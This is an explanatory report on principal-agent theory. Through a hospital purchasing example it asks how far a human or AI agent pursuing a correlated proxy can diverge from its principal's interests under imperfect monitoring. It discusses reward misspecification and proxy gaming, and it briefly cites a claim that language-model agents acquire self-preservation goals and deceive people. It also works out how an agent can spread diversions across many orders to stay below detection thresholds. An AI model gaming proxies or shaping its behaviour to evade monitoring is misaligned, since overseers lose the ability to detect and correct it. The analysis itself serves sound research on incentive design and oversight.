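# How far an agent can diverge from its principal's interests when it pursues a correlated proxy under imperfect monitoring

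## The question and the terms it needs

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, whose aims differ from the principal's and whose conduct the principal only partly observes. Shareholders and managers are one example, and voters and officials are another. Economists have modelled the problem formally since around 1970, but Adam Smith described it in 1776. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) takes as its epigraph his remark that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners managing their own. The paper defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that involves delegating some decision-making authority. The delegation matters most here, because it gives the agent room to depart from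 the principal's interests. A courier on a fixed route has little such room, whereas someone who decides what to buy, and from whom, has a lot.

Legal scholars and computer scientists now apply the same framework to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the economics of principal–agent problems and the common law of agency to analyse AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement.

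A hospital's purchasing agent, which may be a person or a program, chooses suppliers and orders gloves, syringes and linen. In this example the agent favours certain suppliers, meaning that it sometimes gives them an order that a competitor would have filled better or more cheaply. A person may favour an old colleague's firm. A program may favour large suppliers with tidy electronic catalogues because orders to them happened to score well in its training.

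The hospital is the principal. Its interest is what it values, whether or not anyone can measure it. It values supplies that work and arrive on time, at a cost that leaves money for treating patients. No single figure measures all of this. A cheap glove that tears wastes a nurse's time and occasionally causes an infection, and neither harm appears on the invoice.

The agent's objective is whatever its choices maximise, which may differ from its job description and from any goal it would claim to have.

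Signals are what the hospital observes about the agent's actions or their results, such as invoices, a monthly spending report, complaints from the wards and audits. Monitoring is imperfect when the signals are noisy or infrequent, or when they omit something that matters. The hospital's signals have all three problems. Ward complaints depend partly on who is on shift, the auditor comes once a year, and no document lists the suppliers the agent never asked for a quote.

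These things are easy to confuse. A hospital that sees spending fall may conclude that its purchasing has improved, mistaking a signal for the interest itself. It may also take a clean audit as proof that the buyer shares its aims, although a buyer who favours the old colleague only on orders too small for the auditor to examine would also pass. Conversely, a buyer who cares about exactly what the hospital cares about can produce alarming reports in a year when gloves are scarce.

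### Two ways a proxy enters

A proxy is a quantity correlated with the principal's interest that someone or something optimises in place of that interest. The same number can be both a signal and a proxy. The spending report is a signal when the hospital only reads it. Once the hospital pays the buyer a bonus based on the report's figures, the buyer has a reason to optimise those figures, and they become a proxy too.

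A paid agent pursues a proxy when its pay depends on that proxy. Suppose the buyer receives a salary plus 2 per cent of the discounts obtained off suppliers' list prices. Let *m* be the total discount, *w(m)* the resulting pay and *c* the cost of the buyer's effort in money terms. Leaving aside any private pleasure in helping a friend, the buyer chooses the actions that maximize *w(m) − c*. The hospital's interest is not part of that expression, so it affects the buyer's choices only to the extent that discounts coincide with real savings, as they mostly do for ordinary purchases.

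The bonus can then fail in two ways. First, it may be too small to justify the buyer's effort. Suppose a day spent collecting extra quotes would win another $4,000 in genuine discounts. The buyer's share would be $80, so a buyer who values the day at $200 won't collect the quotes. This would happen even if the bonus were based on true savings. Second, the measure may count discounts that save the hospital nothing. Suppose a supplier who used to charge $10,000 for an order doubles the list price to $20,000 and offers half off. The buyer collects $200 on the recorded discount of $10,000, and the hospital pays what it paid before.

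A trained AI system gets its proxy from training. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to every action in every situation, and training then adjusts the system until its behaviour earns high reward. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) trace the alignment problem to differences between the specified reward and what the designer, the user and others affected by the behaviour value. A reward function may fit human values well in the circumstances its designer considered and fail in others, which they compare to the human principal–agent problem. The designer of the purchasing program might score orders on price and punctual delivery and never think of a product recall. The program would then keep buying recalled syringes, and buy more of them as the price fell.

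The system may also end up pursuing something other than the reward. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and more than one disposition may do so. If the large suppliers in the training data were also the good ones, a program that favours large catalogues scores about as well as one that tracks price and quality. This preference is then correlated with the reward, which is itself correlated with the hospital's interest. The hospital can read the bonus formula it wrote for the human buyer, but it has no written statement of the program's preference. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that agents built on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people to pursue them. A preference for certain suppliers is enough to raise the question of this report, even without such goals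 or deception.

### The question as a reader put it

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 8 February 2020, Carlier and Davidson asked whether this branch of economics supports or undermines certain forecasts of harm from AI. They were responding in part to *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, in which the economist Robin Hanson argued that the AI researcher Paul Christiano's fears do not fit the literature on agency failures. Their post originally stated that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring will give agents some rents, meaning gains beyond what they need to take the job. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked for a model that shows this, since agents competing for a job should bid such gains away, and pointed to a lecture model with both conditions and no rent. Carlier and Davidson then changed "will" to "could".

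Another reader asked whether an agent would still gain something under perfect monitoring if the principal had no other agent to turn to and the agent's objective were at least somewhat correlated with the principal's interests. The reader, who claimed no great knowledge of economics, suggested that imperfect monitoring might simply increase how far the agent can depart from those interests at any given level of correlation.

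Let *r* be the correlation between what the agent pursues and what the principal values, *q* the quality of the monitoring, and *G(r, q)* how far the agent can diverge from the principal's interests. The reader suggests that, for every fixed *r*, *G* rises as *q* falls. One could test this by comparing two hospitals whose buyers are equally fond of the same supplier, where one hospital examines every order and the other examines one in fifty. Comparing a fond buyer with an impartial one would instead test the effect of *r*.

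The suggestion might hold for some values of *r* and fail for others. It also assumes that *r* stays fixed while *q* changes, which is not obvious when the new monitoring is a measure the agent can respond to. Another commenter thought that much of the trouble with powerful agents falls under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target. *G* also has no definition yet, and the everyday phrase "get away with" covers at least three quantities.

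### What "get away with" can mean

Divergence can mean an agency rent, which is what the agent receives above the minimum it would accept to take the job. Hanson uses the term in this sense in a remark that Carlier and Davidson quote. The calculation includes everything the agent gets from the job, such as salary, gifts from suppliers and idle afternoons, and subtracts the effort the job takes. The definition needs some adjustment for a program. Carlier and Davidson expect that AI systems will not draw wages, and propose that another resource could replace money in the models, such as computing power beyond what the task requires. They also note that a system can carry little from one run to the next if its operators switch it off after each run. A program also cannot turn the job down, so the minimum it would accept needs a substitute too.

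It can also mean a residual loss, the value the principal loses because the agent's choices still differ from the ones the principal would have wanted. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* uses a closely related term, "agency loss", for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and how the system behaves.

Divergence can also mean that the agent changes its behaviour and the principal does not notice. This third sense concerns what the principal knows and need not involve money.

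The forum post conflates the first two senses. Carlier and Davidson introduce agency rents as a measure of what failure costs the principal, and they repeat in a footnote that rents are a cost to the principal, but under Hanson's definition a rent is something the agent receives. Carlier and Davidson do acknowledge that rents leave much out, and give the example of an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, a harm that rents don't include. The same problem arises even when the agent makes ordinary purchases.

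Suppose the buyer would take the hospital job for a package worth $60,000 a year, after allowing for effort, but a public pay scale sets the salary at $70,000. The hospital pays $10,000 more than it needed to, and the excess is the buyer's rent. The hospital reviews every order and misses nothing, and the buyer places each one as the hospital wants, so there is no residual loss.

In a variation of this example, the buyer sends orders to the old colleague's firm, at a total cost $30,000 above the best offers available. The buyer values working with the colleague at $2,000 a year and has accepted a salary of $58,000 in order to do so. The package is worth exactly $60,000, the same as the next best job, so the buyer earns no rent. The hospital knows about all the orders but allows them, because the only way to stop them would be to hire a second buyer to countersign each one, at $40,000 a year.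 The residual loss is therefore $30,000. A program can produce a visible residual loss without rent even more easily, since a badly chosen reward function may lead it to overpay in a way that the hospital's engineers can see in the logs, without the program gaining anything that resembles income.

An unnoticed change can also occur on its own. After a software update, the program starts to break ties in favour of one glove manufacturer. Its gloves match competitors' gloves in price, quality and delivery time, and the monthly report gives only total spending on gloves, so nobody at the hospital notices the shift. The hospital loses nothing and the program gains nothing. If the manufacturer later raised its prices and the program kept favouring it, the hospital would lose money.

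A rent, a residual loss and an undetected departure from the principal's wishes can occur together. Suppose a buyer on a $60,000 salary steers the same orders to a supplier in return for a secret payment of $5,000. The buyer gains a rent of $5,000, and the hospital bears a residual loss of $30,000 without detecting the departure from what it wanted. Even in this case the rent is a sixth of the loss, so neither figure could serve as an estimate of the other.

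### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

In the standard accounting of the principal's side, Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and the residual loss. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not take certain harmful actions, or that the principal will be compensated if it does.

The hospital example illustrates the sum, with cheaper remedies than a second buyer. Without any checks, favouritism costs the hospital $30,000 a year. Sample audits costing $8,000 would reduce that loss to $12,000. If the buyer also spends $1,000 on an accountant's certificate that discloses all dealings with suppliers, the loss falls to $9,000. The agency cost is then $8,000 + $1,000 + $9,000 = $18,000. Countersigning every order would eliminate the favouritism but cost $40,000, which is more than the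 $30,000 lost without any checks.

Jensen and Meckling measure the residual loss after the principal and the agent have chosen the best levels of monitoring and bonding. If the audits and the certificate are the best available, the hospital's residual loss is therefore the $9,000 that remains, not the $30,000 it would lose with no checks. They can therefore hold that a manager's failure to maximise the firm's value is consistent with efficiency, because removing the remaining loss would cost more than it saves. They add that, because monitoring and bonding cost something, a manager controls some resources that he can use, within limits, for his own ends, and his subordinates can in turn divert some of those resources to theirs.

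This division has no separate category for agency rent. The pay-scale buyer's extra $10,000 passes from the hospital to the buyer, and it is neither spending on bonding nor a loss from a bad purchase. Whether it belongs under monitoring depends on how broadly the term is defined. Jensen and Meckling include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation of the agent's actions. Answering the reader's forum question requires a narrower sense, in which monitoring means the signals the principal receives. If a new bonus scheme or a ban on certain suppliers also counted as better monitoring, one could not vary the monitoring while holding the agent's objective and freedom of choice fixed.

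## Which correlation matters: levels or effects of actions

The reader's *r* is a single correlation, but a measure and the principal's interest can be correlated in two senses. Their levels may rise and fall together from month to month, or the agent's actions may affect both in the same proportions, so that an action that does a lot for the measure also does a lot for the principal. Checking a measure against past records tests the correlation between levels, but an agent whose pay depends on the measure responds to the effects of its actions, because those are all it can change.

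Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts tying the agent's pay to something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the ideal behaviour, even when the agent does not mind risk, and that their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the objective. A measure can be highly correlated with what the principal values and still give the agent poor incentives. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes a common confusion on this point, which later work by Baker cleared up. For example, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also responds to long-run ones, so a manager whose bonus depends on earnings has a reason to neglect the long run.

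### A high correlation with the wrong actions

Suppose the hospital judges its buyer by the monthly underspend, the amount by which recorded spending falls short of the budget. When the world price of gloves drops, the underspend grows, and so does the money left for patients. Suppose these price changes contribute a variance of 9 to both the underspend and the hospital's interest, and unrelated noise adds a variance of 1 to each. If the buyer behaves the same way every month, the correlation between the underspend and the hospital's interest is 9/10 = 0.9.

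Suppose the buyer can inspect gloves on delivery and postpone invoices past the reporting date. Inspection prevents tears and infections but does not change the invoices. Postponement raises the underspend but only changes when the hospital pays. A bonus on the underspend, whatever its size, encourages postponement but not inspection. The correlation of 0.9 came entirely from glove prices, which the buyer does not control.

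Managers do behave like this. Gibbons cites the H.J. Heinz Company, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady earnings growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, both at some cost to the firm.

In the reverse case, a measure correlates poorly with the principal's interest but responds to exactly the right actions. Suppose a laboratory tests a few of the hospital's gloves each month. Inspections raise the score and postponing invoices does not, but with so few gloves the result depends mainly on which ones the laboratory picks. Suppose this luck has a variance of 9, and the buyer's inspections now vary a little, adding a variance of 1 to both the score and the hospital's interest. The score's correlation with the interest is then about 0.1, while the underspend's is still 0.86. The score is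 nevertheless the better target, because if the hospital paid the buyer the full value of each improvement in it, a buyer indifferent to risk would inspect as much as the hospital wanted. For Gibbons, a measure is valuable "if it induces valuable actions", whatever its correlation with the principal's interest.

### The linear model

A simple model makes the point exact. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom introduced agents with several tasks in 1991, and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie gave the idea its standard linear form in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (1994). Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a model with several tasks to describe a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derived the results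 below as a special case of Feltham and Xie's model with a single measure.

Let *a* = (*a₁*, *a₂*, …) list how much the agent does of each action. The value to the principal is *f·a* plus noise, where *f·a* = *f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …* and *f₁* is the value of one more unit of the first action. The measure is *g·a* plus noise of variance *s²*, so one more unit of the first action adds *g₁* to the measure. Effort costs the agent |*a*|²/2, where |*a*|² = *a₁² + a₂² + …*, so each further unit of an action costs more than the last. The agent receives a fixed sum plus *b* times the measure, and may dislike risk, to a degree *k*. With normally distributed noise and the utility function economists usually assume here, the agent values uncertain pay at its average minus *kb²s²*/2.

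The agent chooses the actions that maximise *b(g·a)* − |*a*|²/2. Raising an action by one small unit brings in *b* times its effect on the measure and costs an amount equal to the action's current level, so the agent stops where the two are equal. The chosen action is therefore

*a = bg*.

The principal's values, *f*, do not appear in the formula for the agent's actions. The bonus rate determines how much the agent does, and the measure alone determines how the agent divides its effort among actions.

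The surplus that the two parties share is the value of the actions minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk. Pay drops out, because it only moves money between them. Substituting *a = bg* gives

surplus = *b(f·g)* − *b²*(|*g*|² + *ks²*)/2.

This is largest when the bonus rate is

*b\* = f·g* / (|*g*|² + *ks²*).

If the principal could see and dictate every action, it would choose *a = f*, for an ideal surplus of |*f*|²/2. Dividing the surplus at *b\** by this ideal gives the share achieved:

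share = cos²*θ* × |*g*|² / (|*g*|² + *ks²*).

Here *θ* is the angle between *f* and *g* drawn as arrows, and cos *θ* = *f·g* / (|*f*||*g*|). The cosine equals 1 when the measure responds to the actions in the same proportions as the principal's interest does, and 0 when the arrows are at right angles, as they were for the underspend. The share is alignment, cos²*θ*, multiplied by observability. Alignment is high when distortion is low. Observability depends on how strongly the agent's actions move the measure compared with the noise, weighted by how much the agent minds risk.

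The formula does not include the correlation between the noise in the value and the noise in the measure. Glove prices can raise that correlation to 0.9 or leave it at zero without changing the share, as long as *f*, *g*, *k* and *s²* stay the same.

The fixed sum in the contract divides the surplus. The principal sets it so that the agent gets just enough to take the job, so the agent in this model earns no agency rent, and the principal bears any shortfall from the ideal.

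### The buyer's discounts in numbers

The bonus on discounts from the previous section fits the model well. Suppose the buyer can take two actions. The first, collecting extra quotes, is worth $100,000 a year to the hospital per unit. The second, persuading suppliers to pad their list prices and then discount them, is worth nothing. A unit of quotes adds $80,000 to recorded discounts, because some of the benefit comes as better delivery terms, and a unit of padding adds $60,000. In units of $100,000, *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (0.8, 0.6), so |*g*|² = 1 and cos *θ* = 0.8. Suppose also that *ks²* = 1. These figures are hypothetical and chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

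The best bonus rate is then 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the share achieved is 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. The table compares this contract with others.

| Contract | Value to hospital | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: hospital dictates every action | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Noisy measure, bonus 0.4 | $32,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Noisy measure, bonus 0.8 | $64,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 | $0 |
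| Noisy measure, bonus 1 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | −$20,000 |
| Noise-free measure, bonus 0.8 | $64,000 | $32,000 | $0 | $32,000 |

Removing all the noise from the discount figures doubles the surplus, from $16,000 to $32,000. This is 64 per cent of the ideal, and the most that greater precision can achieve. Of the remaining $18,000, the buyer wastes $11,520 of effort on padding, and the other $6,480 is lost because the buyer collects too few quotes. The hospital could get the ideal number of quotes by raising the bonus rate to 1.25, but this would also increase padding, and the surplus would fall to about $21,900.

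The table also shows how quickly too strong an incentive does harm. In general, the surplus at a bonus *b* equals the best surplus multiplied by (*b/b\**)(2 − *b/b\**), which is zero at twice the best bonus and negative beyond that. A flat salary produces no effort in this model, and so no surplus, so a bonus above 2*b\** is worse than no bonus. With these numbers, a hospital that paid its buyer a full dollar for every dollar of recorded discounts would leave itself and the buyer together $20,000 worse off than under a flat salary, even though it might think it was giving the buyer an owner's incentives.

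Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a case with no noise. The principal values only the first of two actions, but the measure counts both equally. Holmström interprets the second action as manipulation and shows that the bonus rate should be less than 1. With the quadratic effort costs used here, cos²*θ* is 1/2 and the best bonus rate is also 1/2, which yields half the ideal surplus. At a bonus rate of 1, the agent does one unit of each action, and the surplus is zero because the useful unit is worth 1 and the effort for both actions costs 1.

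Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' performance daily and rewarded them for selling more products to existing customers. As the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts raised measured performance but earned the bank only about $2.6 million, while it lost $185 million in penalties and far more through damage to its reputation. Counting accounts more often would not have helped, because a fake account added as much to the count as a real one. Holmström also notes that employees tend to like measures they can control, such as costs, but that these are often partial and poorly aligned with the value the firm wants. In the formula, such measures combine high observability with a low cos²*θ*.

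### What this means for the reader's question

If *r* is read as cos *θ* and *q* as observability, the model supports the reader's suggestion when divergence means the shortfall from the ideal. At any fixed alignment above zero, noisier monitoring increases that shortfall, provided that the principal adjusts the bonus to the noise. The size of the effect depends on alignment, because the alignment and observability factors multiply. In the buyer's case, removing the noise recovers 32 per cent of the ideal surplus. If cos *θ* were 0.3, it would recover only 4.5 per cent, and if cos *θ* were zero, nothing.

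The suggestion fails if divergence means how much the agent does that the principal does not want. With the noisy measure and its best bonus, the buyer does 0.24 units of padding. Better monitoring that removes the noise lets the hospital offer a stronger bonus, which doubles the padding to 0.48. The hospital still gains overall because genuine quotes double as well.

Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, but his version of the model assumes a risk-neutral agent, which sets *k* to zero and makes observability equal to 1 whatever the noise. He thinks this assumption is more reasonable for contracts between firms than for individuals. When the agent is risk-averse, the two factors count equally in the formula, so a perfectly aligned measure with an observability of 0.5 achieves the same share as a noise-free measure with a cos²*θ* of 0.5.

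The model's noise term implies that principals should offer smaller bonuses where results are more uncertain, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) argues that empirical research has not confirmed this pattern. Something other than the agent's dislike of risk may therefore determine how strong real incentives are.

### Does the shape of the bonus matter?

The model assumes that pay rises linearly with the measure, which is not generally the best arrangement. James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that, for a single task with normally distributed noise, a principal can come as close as it likes to the ideal by paying a fixed wage above some low threshold and imposing a severe penalty below it. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It relies on ever harsher penalties and on an agent who cannot adjust along the way. A salesperson with a monthly target can track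 their progress, and may delay a sale until the next month once the target is met or out of reach. Linear pay removes this reason to delay because each sale earns the same amount. Holmström and Milgrom found in 1987 that, under certain assumptions, linear pay is optimal when the agent keeps choosing effort as results come in.

A cleverer pay rule could therefore improve on the observability factor, but it could not raise the ceiling set by cos²*θ*. Under any rule based on this one measure, the buyer's actions affect pay only through *g·a*, the total they add to recorded discounts. The easiest way to reach any given total is to mix quotes and padding in the proportions 0.8 to 0.6, so the buyer will do that whether the incentive is a commission, a prize or a threat of dismissal.

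A second measure can change the mix of actions the buyer chooses. Suppose the hospital could also record, without error, how much its suppliers had padded their list prices. It could pay the buyer 1.25 times the recorded discounts and deduct 0.75 for each unit of padding. Each unit of padding would then add 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 to the buyer's pay and subtract the same amount, while each unit of quotes would add what it is worth to the hospital. The buyer would therefore choose the ideal actions. Feltham and Xie's original model allows for several measures for this reason. "Better monitoring" can mean less noise in an existing signal or a new signal that responds to different actions, and only a new signal can raise the ceiling.

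### When some tasks are harder than others

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all actions are equally costly to the agent and that doing more of one does not make another easier or harder. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off between Insurance and Well-Allocated Effort*, proves that among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio (|*g*|²/*s*²), a perfectly aligned one is guaranteed to be the best only if costs are equal and independent across tasks. Otherwise the best measure may be almost at right angles to the principal's interest.

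Suppose the buyer has two equally valuable tasks, visiting factories and checking delivery records, and that visiting takes nine times as much effort as the same amount of checking. Let *f* = (1, 1) and *ks²* = 2. A perfectly aligned measure, *g* = (1, 1), yields about 36 per cent of the ideal surplus. A measure with the same signal-to-noise ratio that ignores factory visits, *g* = (0, √2), yields 45 per cent. The original formula would have given 50 and 25 per cent respectively, reversing the order.

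This is because the buyer will do little visiting under either scheme. A measure that concentrates on records more clearly tracks the task that responds to incentives, so the hospital gets more useful effort for each unit of risk it imposes. Without noise or risk aversion, this advantage disappears and an aligned measure is again best.

Budde shows that the angle can also mislead when tasks interact. In his example, the principal values only the first of two actions, while the measure counts both, so cos²*θ* is 1/2. But doing more of the second action reduces the effort the first requires, as when keeping a good supplier database makes it easier to collect quotes. Some of the apparently wasted effort is therefore useful, and a risk-neutral agent would achieve 3/4 of the ideal surplus. Budde also compares this measure with a perfectly aligned one that has the same ordinary signal-to-noise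 ratio, and finds that the principal does better with the distorted measure if the agent is sufficiently risk-averse.

Both authors repair the formula by including the costs of effort. The behaviour that the measure produces has to align with the behaviour the principal would choose after allowing for how hard each task is. Schnedler points out that this repair requires information that the agent probably has and the principal does not. An employee also has good reason to misreport which parts of the job are difficult.

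### When the principal does not know the distortion

Even with equal costs, the principal needs to know *f·g* to set the best bonus. Because *b\** is proportional to *f·g*, a principal who overestimates *f·g* by more than a factor of two will set a bonus above 2*b\** and do worse than with a flat salary. Suppose the hospital believes that cos *θ* is 0.8 when it is really 0.3, with everything else as in the discount example. It then sets the bonus at 0.4 instead of the best rate, 0.15, and the surplus is −$4,000.

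Past records may not show the hospital how padding list prices would affect the measure. While the buyer is on a flat salary, nobody has a reason to pad prices, so the records contain little evidence of the effect and mostly show the correlation in levels.

Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, estimate the association between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the organisation introduces the measure, and take a change in the association as a sign of distortion. They find evidence of distortion in data from a public-sector organisation. The method is attractive because agents usually hide gaming from researchers, and the test does not require observing it directly.

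The underspend example shows how such a test could work. Before the bonus, the underspend's correlation with the hospital's interest is 0.9. Suppose a group of similar hospitals introduces the bonus, and some buyers can postpone many invoices while others can postpone few. Postponement then adds variation to the underspend that is unrelated to the hospitals' interests. If the added variance is 12.5, the correlation falls to 9/√(10 × 22.5) = 0.6.

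But if every buyer postponed the same amount every month, each underspend would be higher by the same constant, and the correlation would stay at 0.9. A steady correlation is therefore weaker evidence that buyers aren't gaming the measure than a fall is that they are. The test also requires a record of the true goal for at least a sample of cases, and a hospital that had one for every order could base its buyer's pay on that instead.

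## How far an agent can move before it is noticed

In the linear model, noise makes the buyer's pay risky. It also makes the buyer's misconduct harder to detect. If glove orders normally cost a little more or less than the hospital expects, a buyer can slightly overpay a friend's firm and the hospital will put the difference down to chance. The undetected range is how far an agent can move from the behaviour the principal wants before the risk of detection exceeds a stated level. The principal's loss depends on this range and on how far the agent wants to move.

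### Two limits on divergence

The following model is an illustration assembled from standard results. Let *a* = (*a₁*, …, *aₘ*) now measure how far the agent's action lies from the one the principal wants, in each of *m* respects. The principal loses |*a*|²/2, and the agent, whose ideal action is *β*, loses |*a* − *β*|²/2. Because monitoring is imperfect, the principal overlooks any action with |*a*| up to *ρ*, the undetected range, and notices and punishes any action beyond it. Suppose for now that the punishment is always heavy enough to keep the agent inside the range.

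An agent whose ideal lies within the range simply chooses it. Otherwise the agent moves towards *β* and stops at the edge. The principal's loss is therefore

loss = min(|*β*|, *ρ*)²/2.

Disagreement limits how far the agent wants to go, monitoring limits how far it can go, and the smaller limit binds.

Suppose the hospital's buyer tilts orders towards an old colleague's firm and keeps surplus stock to avoid reordering, both against the hospital's wishes. In units that make the two departures harm the hospital equally, let the buyer's preferred departure be *β* = (3, 4), so |*β*| = 5. The hospital loses 12.5 without monitoring, but only 0.5 if the buyer can move just *ρ* = 1 before it is noticed. Raising *ρ* from 5 to 10 does not increase the loss, because the buyer does not want to go further than 5. The forum reader's suggestion that divergence rises as monitoring worsens therefore holds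 only until the agent is already doing what it likes.

The formula assumes that the agent knows about the monitoring and adjusts to it. A purchasing program with a fixed preference might not. The engineers notice and retrain the program only if its preference takes it beyond *ρ*. An undetected preference can still cause a loss of at most *ρ*²/2, but a mildly misaligned program may end up causing a larger loss than a badly misaligned one, which the engineers catch.

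### From correlation to disagreement

We can connect *β* with *r* by drawing possible actions at random. Each of an action's *m* numbers follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The principal and the agent each rate every action, and *r* is the correlation between their ratings.

The two ratings share the term −|*a*|²/2, whose variance is *ms*⁴/2. Apart from a constant, the agent's rating also contains *β·a*, whose variance is |*β*|²*s*². These terms are uncorrelated because the normal distribution is symmetric. The correlation is then the square root of the shared part's fraction of the variance in the agent's rating, which simplifies to

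*r* = 1/√(1 + 2|*β*|²/(*ms*²)).

With *m* = 2, *s* = 10 and *β* = (3, 4), the correlation *r* is 0.89, yet the unmonitored loss is 12.5. Most of the random options are far from what either party wants, at a typical distance of about 14, and most of the correlation comes from both parties rating these options badly. The agent, however, chooses among the good options, where the two disagree.

Adding more terrible options raises the correlation without helping the principal. If *s* rises to 100 while *β* stays the same, *r* rises to 0.999 and the unmonitored loss remains 12.5. If *r* instead stays at 0.89 while *s* rises to 100, |*β*| must be 50 and the loss is 1,250. A correlation therefore indicates how far the agent wants to go only relative to how much the options vary.

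With *s* = 10, *m* = 2 and *ρ* = 1, the binding limit changes at *r* = 0.995. Raising the correlation from 0.89 to 0.95 would not reduce the hospital's loss, because the buyer would still want to go further than the monitoring allows. Above 0.995, a higher correlation reduces the loss, but tighter monitoring has no effect until *ρ* falls below |*β*|.

### Watching one thing and not another

Monitoring often covers some kinds of departure and omits others. Suppose the hospital tracks only the tilt towards the colleague's firm, with a range of 1. The buyer chooses (1, 4), and the hospital loses (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. If the hospital tracks only the surplus stock, with the same range, the buyer chooses (3, 1) and the loss is 5. Tracking both, each with its own range of 1, would reduce the loss to 1.

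The hospital gains more by watching stock because stock is where the buyer's wishes differ most from its own. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, reach a similar conclusion in a richer model, in which more informative monitoring costs the firm more. Their motivating case is a call centre that uses speech-analysis software to give conversations ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". They find that when an agent has several tasks, the firm should spend more on assessing those the agent is more inclined to shirk. That inclination depends partly on the contract itself, so a firm that starts to measure one task more precisely may need to change how closely it assesses the others.

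In the hospital's case, the choice requires knowing *β*, at least roughly. The correlation of 0.89 isn't enough to determine it, because *β* = (4, 3) would produce the same correlation but reverse the answer.

### What noisy records can reveal

So far we have assumed *ρ*, but we can derive it statistically. Suppose the hospital compares the cost of each order with a benchmark. When the buyer behaves as the hospital wants, the difference averages zero and varies by chance with standard deviation *σ*. A buyer who diverts money shifts the average by *δ* per order. After *n* orders, the hospital applies a rule to the records to decide whether to raise an alarm.

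Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily data can distinguish two processes. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under one process to its probability under the other, taken over data from the first process. It is zero when the processes are identical. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation *σ* and means that differ by *δ*, it is *δ*²/(2*σ*²). The divergence adds up across independent observations, so for *n* independent orders it is *nδ*²/(2*σ*²).

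Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on detection. It states that the probabilities of any event under two processes differ by at most the square root of half their divergence. An alarm is an event, whichever rule triggers it. The chance that a diverting buyer sets off the alarm therefore exceeds the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that an honest buyer does so, by at most

√(*nδ*²/(4*σ*²)) = *δ*√*n*/(2*σ*).

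Suppose the buyer will accept up to 10 percentage points of added risk, and let *σ* be $1,000. Over 100 orders, the buyer can safely divert $20 per order, or $2,000 in all. Over 10,000 orders, the safe amount per order falls to $2, but the total rises to $20,000.

In general, for an added risk of *ε*, the safe shift is 2*εσ*/√*n* per order and the safe total is 2*εσ*√*n*. With a hundred times as many orders, the buyer can hide a tenth as much in each but ten times as much overall. The total grows because chance variation in the cost of *n* orders has a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*, and the buyer can hide a fixed fraction of that, here one fifth.

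The inequality holds for every possible alarm rule, so it tends to overstate what the hospital can achieve. With normal noise, the best rule in these examples adds 8 percentage points of risk, not 10, and only by raising a false alarm nearly half the time. A hospital that tolerates false alarms in 5 per cent of reviews would catch this buyer in 7.4 per cent of reviews.

Whether the growing total matters depends on how the loss rises with the size of each shift. A stolen dollar costs the hospital a dollar, so the total loss from theft rises with the square root of *n*. The first model's quadratic loss fits departures from a best choice better, because ordering slightly too many gloves does almost no harm. If the loss on each order is *δ*²/2, the safe shifts produce a total loss of 2 whether there are 100 orders or 10,000.

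The buyer has to spread the diversion across orders to keep it hard to detect. Taking all 20 units from a single order would shift that order by two standard deviations. If the hospital examined that order on its own, the diversion could raise the chance of an alarm by up to 68 percentage points.

### When more records do not help

The calculation assumes that chance affects each order independently. But a change in the glove market, which the hospital can't measure separately, could also shift all the year's orders by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Averaging over more orders reduces the independent noise but not this common shift. With the shift included, the buyer can divert about 0.2 units per order over 10,000 orders, or about 2,000 units in all, ten times as much as before. Beyond 10,000 orders, the safe total grows almost in proportion to the number of orders.

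The hospital also needs a benchmark from a period when the buyer was honest, or from other honest buyers. If the buyer has favoured the colleague's firm from the first day, the inflated prices may look normal in the hospital's own records, and no number of those records would show a shift.

### How large a penalty has to be

The buyer's tolerance for risk depends on what happens after an alarm. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. If *Y* is the offender's income from the offence, including any psychic benefit, *F* the money equivalent of the punishment, *p* the chance of conviction and *U* the offender's utility, the expected utility is

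*pU*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*).

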